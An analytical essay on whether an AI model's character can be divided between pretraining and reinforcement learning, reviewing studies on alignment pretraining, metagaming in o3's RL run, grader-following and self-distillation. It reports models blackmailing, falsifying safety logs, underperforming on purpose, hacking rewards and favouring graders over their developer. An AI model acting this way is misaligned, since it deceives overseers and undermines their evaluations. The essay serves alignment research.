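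Most of the comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, where the text could be varied more quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios. Training on about 30 million tokens of Claude behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. Regenerating the responses so that Claude also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and expanding this dataset to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

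Just 3 million tokens of a different kind achieved the same improvement. In this data, the user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. In the final step of making the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Training on either version took almost the same compute, because the rewriting changed the content of the responses and not how many tokens the model had to process.

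### One per cent of the pretraining text

Pretraining content can also have disproportionate effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They tested whether a model trained on text about badly behaved AI learns to predict that an AI assistant will behave badly, and then acts accordingly.

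The experiment compared four models. The first was trained on an unfiltered corpus. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Other text from the corpus replaced the removed data. The remaining two were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and plot summaries. One model's documents showed an AI choosing to behave well in a high-stakes situation, and the other's showed an AI choosing to behave badly.

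The test had 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one, which would usually help the AI to gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any post-training:

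| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models have a compute ratio of zero, since none had been through RL. Someone who uses the ratio could attribute the differences between them to the content of pretraining, but would have more trouble explaining why influence wasn't proportional to compute even within pretraining. Replacing over 9% of the text reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the first set of questions, while adding 1% of a different kind of text reduced them by 36. If a token from one document can have many times the effect of a token from another, there is little reason to expect a FLOP of RL and a FLOP of pretraining to have equal effects.

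The timing of the documents in training also matters. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of them either in midtraining only or in a short extra stage that made up the last 1% of base-model training. This late training changed the base models' answers more than spreading ten times as many documents throughout training. After post-training, it was less clear which timing had the larger effect. The model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only at the end.

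Both models went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, while the model trained with extra documents on aligned AI did so 9% of the time.

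The documents on misaligned AI had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them misbehaved less than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, in which case text that worsens a model's behaviour at first can improve it after post-training.

The study tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task with tools. The synthetic documents averaged roughly 2,800 for each matching question, which is close to teaching to the test. The textbook questions are a better check, but they use the same format. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because of the cost. The extra documents on aligned AI also lowered average scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 points. The most important limitation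 for the compute ratio is that post-training didn't include RL, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point difference would survive a large amount of RL.

### Whether the documents' effect survives reinforcement learning

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested this on a model similar to o4-mini. After pretraining, they trained separate copies on about 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents, and kept a third copy that was trained on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training that could have obscured the documents' effect.

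On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the order Tice and colleagues would predict, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of documents produced similar results on most tests, and both models trained on them did at least as well as the model trained on neither. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on any text about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AI in the text behaved well. When the models acted as agents, for example in a coding task that could be completed only by cheating, they didn't differ significantly on average.

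As situations became less like those in the documents, additional RL affected alignment more than the documents did. These results seriously weaken any claim that Tice and colleagues found a general way to determine a model's character, and they are some of the best evidence that RL can outweigh pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, however, got a lasting effect by training models on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution. A large, carefully constructed set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%. They report that the improvement persisted through RL and that alignment continued to improve during it. The stories weren't about blackmail or the dilemmas in the tests, so the model had to generalise from them.

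The studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the disagreement. OpenAI used one existing dataset and left out safety training, while Anthropic developed its documents over many attempts and used supervised examples to adapt its models to conversation. OpenAI's researchers say that other documents, or more of them, might work better. Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests another possible reason, because their documents taught a model to connect two things it hadn't already connected but failed to break an association it already had. If that explains the disagreement, whether the documents' effect survives RL would depend on what the model had learned before reading them, as well as on how much RL followed.

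### Dispositions that change over an RL run

The best evidence that the amount of RL matters comes from comparing checkpoints from a single RL run. The checkpoints share the same pretraining, so the compute ratio rises with each step while the rest of the training setup stays fixed.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied an RL run from the training of OpenAI's o3 that came before any safety training. During the run, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training tasks didn't include alignment tests, so RL on other tasks had made the model more likely to suspect one.

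Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) analysed the run in more detail in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. On capability tests, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test. But metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the answer, increased on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't account for the increase, because metagaming became steadily more common in a test that gives the model a chance to falsify safety logs, while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

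Incentives did make a difference. In one test, references to being evaluated became significantly more common as RL continued when the prompt said that scoring above a certain level would prevent the model's deployment. There was no such increase when the prompt said that scoring below that level would prevent deployment.

Metagaming increased during RL, but misbehaviour didn't necessarily increase with it. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during RL but showed no significant net change. Reward hacking in the training tasks also remained rare. So even within this run, the ratio could track only some of the model's dispositions.

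The training between the end of this run and o3's release then changed the same tendencies in different directions:

| Test | Metagaming, end of the run | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Part of the fall in the first row may have occurred because the model kept reasoning about graders without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet distinguish that from a real improvement.

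A second series from o3's capability training does not rely on what the model writes about itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each of several checkpoints. They trained one copy on documents saying that its grader rewards a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other on documents saying the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use the style, called the "grader gap", shows which authority the model follows. For example, if the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

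This gap generally grew from early to late checkpoints. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. In a related test of honesty, the model promised not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. Late in RL, its honesty depended much more than it had earlier on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

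To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. That training increased gpt-oss-120b's grader gap from an average of 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The two o3 studies support each other, but they are closer to one case than two because both concern the early training of the same model. Evidence from other developers is thinner. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (safety testing report) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that a monitor of the model's internal activity found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior. Neither result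 measures how far the model would follow a grader against its developer's wishes.

More RL can also improve behaviour. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, alignment improved during RL on every conversational test except blackmail, even though none of the training was about safety. Olmo 3.1's safety score rose when Ai2 extended its RL run.

Additional RL compute sometimes has little effect on a model. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat and then levelled off. By then the model was cheating in nearly every rollout and earning the same reward, so its weights almost stopped changing. Continuing the run would keep raising the compute ratio without changing the model much further.

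### Effects that belong to neither stage alone

After the o3 results, one might ask how much of a model's character comes from RL and how much from pretraining. The answer is easy to interpret if the two influences simply add up, but if they interact, there may be no shares to compare. A comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes this kind of comparison, quoting the view that pretraining is "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model" and that post-training matters much more.

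Here is an invented example with four models. Some read documents about cheating before RL, and some went through RL in which cheating was possible. The figures are the rates at which they misbehave:

| | No RL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2% | 4% |
| Documents | 3% | 30% |

RL adds 2 points without the documents and 27 with them. The documents add 1 point without RL and 26 with it. Together they add 28 points, 25 more than the sum of their separate effects.

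If the last model misbehaved 5% of the time, dividing the influence would be easy. RL would add 2 points with or without the documents, the documents would add 1 point with or without RL, and RL's share would be two-thirds. At 30%, RL's share depends on which we add first. Adding the documents first gives them 1 of the 28 points and RL the other 27, or 96%. Adding RL first gives it 2 points, or 7%. Training did add the documents first, but that doesn't make RL responsible for 96% of the result, since removing the documents would also have prevented almost all of the misbehaviour.

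Shapley averaging, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, takes the average over both orders:

- Documents: (1 + 26) / 2 = 13.5 points
- RL: (2 + 27) / 2 = 14.5 points

These add up to 28, and RL's share is 52%. The method gets this share by splitting the 25 joint points equally, which nothing about the four models requires. The method is a rule for sharing credit, and may be useful for dividing a cost or a payment.

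RL's share also depends on the scale we use to measure the change. The documents multiply the rate of misbehaviour by 1.5 without RL and by 7.5 with it, while RL multiplies the rate by 2 without the documents and by 10 with them. Shapley averaging on the logarithms of these factors gives RL 55% instead of 52%. The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from the choice of scale, because the models are the same.

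None of these calculations uses compute. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute, the documents 0.1 and RL 10. The compute ratio is then 10% for the RL model trained without the documents and 9.99% for the one trained with them. RL adds 2 points to the first model and 27 to the second, so the model that RL changed far more has a slightly lower ratio.

Real experiments have produced interactions like this. Besides their documents presenting cheating as acceptable, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 that described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. Neither training Llama on these documents nor teaching it to cheat through RL made it reason that way much more often, but doing both raised the rate substantially. That increase can't be meaningfully divided between the two stages, because each had almost no effect without the other.

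*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a model's earlier safety training can increase or decrease the harmful misalignment that RL produces, depending on how the RL environment is designed. If safety training lowered misbehaviour by 10 points in one environment and raised it by 10 in another, its average effect would be zero even though it changed the model's behaviour in both.

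If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training mostly selects among characters a model already has, the effects of pretraining and RL should often interact, because the same reward could select different characters from different base models. They should also interact if RL gradually weakens a pretrained character, since how long that takes would depend on how firmly pretraining had established it. Neither view implies that each stage's influence is proportional to its compute.

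A single compute share would also have to cover many different tendencies. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on a large set of alignment evaluations across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, though one underlying factor explained 28% of the variation. RL could therefore have a large influence on whether a model games its tests and a small one on whether it flatters users.

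Statistics could still show whether differences in behaviour among the models developers build come mostly from differences in RL or in pretraining, but the answer would depend on which models exist. In the invented example, all the variation between models would come from RL if every developer's corpus contained the documents, and from the documents if every developer ran the same RL. Since most developers pretrain on much of the same web text, including writing about AI, comparisons between their models can make pretraining look unimportant even where RL would have had a very different effect without that pretraining.

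## OpenAI and Microsoft: attempts to keep pretraining separate

If nobody can divide a model's character between its training stages, we could instead measure the pretrained model directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a single number for this. He grants that new methods can blur the line between training phases, but holds that we can still separate creating a model's latent abilities, which happens in pretraining, from eliciting them afterwards through prompting, fine-tuning or RL. Microsoft has tried to separate the stages more literally. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose pretraining data excludes text written by language models, as far as the company's filters could find it.

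### One number for the base model

Pachocki's number is log-perplexity, which is the pretraining loss averaged over the tokens of a text held out from training. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The losses (−log p) are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.80. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

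OpenAI's held-out text is its own internal codebase. Pachocki pairs the values with the abilities that appeared around them (the middle column assumes natural logarithms and gives the geometric mean):

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
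| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

He wants developers to agree on a minimum value and keep to it until they can understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning.

One advantage of the proposal over counting compute is that log-perplexity improves when a developer finds a more efficient training method and gets a better base model from the same FLOPs. The proposal also avoids most of the problems with the ratio. We can measure how well Olmo 3's base model predicts a text without deciding whether the reasoning traces in its training data count as pretraining or RL, and without tracking down the models that wrote them. But this measures what the base model can predict, not how much compute the developer used on each stage.

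### Creating and eliciting abilities

Pachocki's main evidence for the distinction is OpenAI's history. GPT-4 could already make good use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop the targeted training that produced its reasoning models. The chess experiment also fits the distinction, because pretraining loss predicted scores after RL very closely. So does Yue and colleagues' finding that base models solved more problems than their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts. If RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, a large RL budget doesn't necessarily produce a fundamentally different model.

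The distinction is untestable if an ability counts as "latent" whenever some later training can bring it out. By that standard, even superhuman chess would be latent in the random starting weights of a network trained only with RL. Testing the distinction would require a limit on how much training counts as elicitation, or a criterion such as whether the base model ever succeeds in a fixed number of attempts.

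By that kind of criterion, the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that RL extended skills at the edge of what pretraining had covered but couldn't build on skills that were absent. This supports a weaker version of Pachocki's claim, in which pretraining sets the starting point for RL and strongly affects how far it gets, but RL still creates some abilities.

The developer also has to choose which checkpoint to call the base model. Olmo 3's midtraining, which greatly improved its mathematics, presumably lowered its loss on mathematical text too. Measuring loss after midtraining therefore counts whatever the model learned from o4-mini and QwQ traces as pretraining. Separating the stages is still a problem, though a smaller one than it was for the ratio.

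### Four limits and a flat stretch

Pachocki lists four limits of his own:

- Developers use different test sets and training mixtures, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining. Reasoning before an answer greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its log-perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. He expects smaller gains to correspond to larger leaps in ability as models approach it.

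The third limit matters most for a comparison with RL. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and he sees a huge gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

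Even if GPT-5.2's abilities were already latent in a base model like GPT-4's, as Pachocki could argue, eliciting them took years of work that a limit on log-perplexity would not have restrained. If the purpose is to pace the development of dangerous abilities, developers would need a second limit for the work done after pretraining.

This limit depends partly on how the test is run. The model normally has to predict each token immediately. Letting it write a thought first, as in RLP, could capture some of the benefit of reasoning, but the test would then take far more compute and would no longer measure pretraining alone.

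The flat stretch could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer divides a file into 250 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. If a second tokenizer divides the same file into 200 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 200, but its average is 1.00. If the newer tokenizer divides OpenAI's code into fewer tokens, an uncorrected chart would understate the progress of later models.

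Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's broader suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

A different test set could produce a different curve. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised the common practice of reporting perplexity on one undivided body of text, and built a benchmark that measures it across hundreds of domains. Scores can differ widely between domains. Microsoft's base model scored 0.244 bits per byte on held-out code and 0.442 on held-out questions and answers (lower is better). Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies on that number most, but he concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

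Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares log-loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the breakthrough in mathematics was caused by the improvement to 0.76, since the models were improving in many other ways at the same time.

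### RL-derived text and dispositions

Pachocki's post doesn't compare base models pretrained with and without RL-derived data, so it doesn't show how such data affects the score. The effect may depend on who wrote the test. If OpenAI's RL-trained models wrote some of its internal code, a base model that had read other code by those models would probably predict it better, partly because it had learned their habits.

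Microsoft AI discloses that its suite of nearly 40 held-out evaluations includes recorded sessions between people and the company's earlier models, in coding and general conversation. Microsoft used this suite to choose the mixture of pretraining data. Even a corpus with no model-written text can therefore be partly selected for how well it teaches a model to predict conversations with AI.

Small experiments may not settle the effect of RL-derived data, because the best mixture can change with scale. Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science and mathematics and the other with extra code. The first was better at predicting scientific text early on, as expected from smaller models, but the second overtook it about halfway through training. Microsoft suspects that two repetitive sources of scientific text helped at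 first but had too little variety for a long training run.

Pachocki connects log-perplexity to dispositions in only one way. He expects models with lower log-perplexity to become more aware of being evaluated or trained, and current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. But evaluation awareness changed a great deal during o3's RL run, even though every checkpoint in that run shared the same base model and so would have the same score on Pachocki's measure.

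Base models with similar scores could also differ in character. Tice and colleagues greatly changed how often their models chose misaligned actions by varying about 1% of the pretraining data, and a test on held-out code would probably detect little of that difference. Pachocki offers log-perplexity as a measure of intelligence, and this limitation doesn't count against that use. But people who cite the compute ratio as evidence about character can't simply use log-perplexity instead.

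### Microsoft's attempt at a human corpus

MAI-Thinking-1 has about 35 billion active parameters out of roughly a trillion. Microsoft pretrained its base model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, then midtrained it on another 3.55 trillion. All the midtraining data came from the pretraining corpus, and Microsoft added no reasoning traces or other synthetic text. Whether midtraining is counted by its loss or by the origin of its data should therefore make little difference for this model, unlike for Olmo 3.

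Microsoft took several steps to keep model-written text out:

- It used no synthetic text from language models and no ready-made open training datasets.
- It ran a filter for AI-generated content across the whole corpus.
- It blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, mainly to keep out the answers to benchmark questions.
- Where a language model helped to extract text from web pages, the model could only keep or delete passages and couldn't add any.

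Microsoft's main reason is that a model should learn its abilities rather than inherit them from another model. It argues that inherited abilities are quicker to acquire but lack the steerability and robustness needed for long RL runs. The body of the report presents this as a design principle and includes no experiment comparing MAI-Thinking-1 with an otherwise identical model trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

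Models still influenced the corpus by helping to select its documents. Language models judged the quality of some documents, and a Qwen embedding model, which represents texts as numbers so they can be compared, identified near-duplicates for removal. Microsoft says in its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) that it didn't use publicly available general-purpose models to create outputs for direct training, which is compatible with using outside models as filters.

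Microsoft kept RL-derived text out of pretraining, but the two stages weren't independent because it designed pretraining partly to suit the later RL. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a small fraction of its peak by the end of pretraining. Microsoft lowered it less because this improved results after RL. It also put more science, mathematics and code into midtraining to prepare the model for RL on reasoning.

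### The reinforcement learning and its restarts

Microsoft started RL from a model that had not been trained on any curated reasoning traces. It used a modified form of GRPO to train three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for coding and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' outputs and gave that model a final, lighter round of RL.

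The ratio's denominator is easy to estimate. By the 6ND rule, pretraining and midtraining together used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Microsoft reports that the pretraining run on 8,192 chips lost 51 hours to overhead, about 10% of its length, so the run lasted around 21 days and used about 174,000 GPU-days.

The numerator is harder to estimate, because the chapter on RL gives no total compute or duration, but it reports that the largest RL job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated rollouts and 768 trained the model. If that job had run for 36 days, it would have matched pretraining in GPU-time (ignoring its slightly newer type of chip). The ratio of RL to pretraining FLOPs would have been only about a quarter, even if the 768 training chips had been as busy as the chips in pretraining, so the choice of unit matters as much for this model as it did for Grok 4.

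Restarts add a second problem. When an RL run collapsed, or when a better base model became available, Microsoft collected about a million successful reasoning traces from the run, fine-tuned a midtrained checkpoint on them, and continued RL from there. This method, called self-distillation, keeps much of what the model learned in the earlier run but discards its weights. Microsoft repeatedly restarted the longest run, on science and mathematics, in this way and changed base models along the way.

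Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute, one specialist went through three RL runs of 5 units each with restarts between them, and the final model had 1 unit of RL. The final model's ratio is 1% if only its own RL counts and 16% if the specialist's runs count too. Excluding synthetic text from pretraining doesn't help choose between these figures.

Microsoft's filtering of AI-generated text from its pretraining data makes each version of the ratio possible to calculate. Apart from whatever the filters missed, Microsoft did all the RL behind MAI-Thinking-1 itself and presumably has records of it. DeepSeek couldn't calculate the ratio for V3-Base, because the model's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. If Microsoft published the compute for every run, outsiders could calculate whichever version they wanted.

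Such a table would still be a poor guide to the model's dispositions. In the fine-tuning that combined the specialists, helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because the reasoning traces for science and programming were much longer. Compute is roughly proportional to tokens, so the data that most directly concerns how the model treats people used about 2% of that stage's compute. Microsoft found it important to balance the mixture by number of examples, and reports that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice.

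Self-distillation might also preserve unwanted traits. Microsoft can filter out traces that show undesirable reward hacking, such as searching a project's history for the solution. But through subliminal learning, a model can pick up traits that aren't visible in the traces it trains on. This works best when both models share a starting point, and after a collapse, the new model may start from the same midtrained checkpoint as the model that wrote the traces. It is unknown whether subliminal learning occurred here.

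### What the filters miss

Microsoft AI claims only to have made an effort to remove AI-generated content. The web pages in its training data run to September 2025 and the PDFs to December 2025. Microsoft says its own web crawl began in February 2024, when people had already been posting chatbots' answers online for over a year, and DeepSeek released R1 during the period the crawl covers. The public code, which supplied more than half of the training tokens, runs to June 2025 and could include programs that models wrote.

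If RL-trained models wrote 1% of the pretraining text and the filters missed it, that would be 300 billion tokens, about 36 times as many as the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining mixture. Reclassifying those tokens by origin would add only about one percentage point to the compute ratio. But nobody could reclassify them, because undetected text counts as human writing under every method. Counting by origin can therefore give only a minimum for the amount of RL-derived data.

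A one-point difference in the ratio could matter a lot or hardly at all. Most model-written web text is probably finished answers without the reasoning behind them, and the models that generated it had different base models from Microsoft's, which should weaken any hidden signals. Microsoft's model could still learn visible habits, such as flattery or overconfidence, through ordinary imitation. A filter may also miss the model-written text that looks most human, and subliminal learning is a reason not to assume that such text is harmless.

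Microsoft has since adopted Pachocki's measure. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that a newer base model, MAI-2 Base, has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which he puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. For other developers, he suggests bits per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and new test sets, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set was a special case.

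Suleyman doesn't say in his statement whether MAI-2 Base's training data excluded model-written text. If Microsoft excluded such text and OpenAI didn't, the two companies reached similar scores with very different amounts of RL-derived data, and nobody could tell that from the scores.
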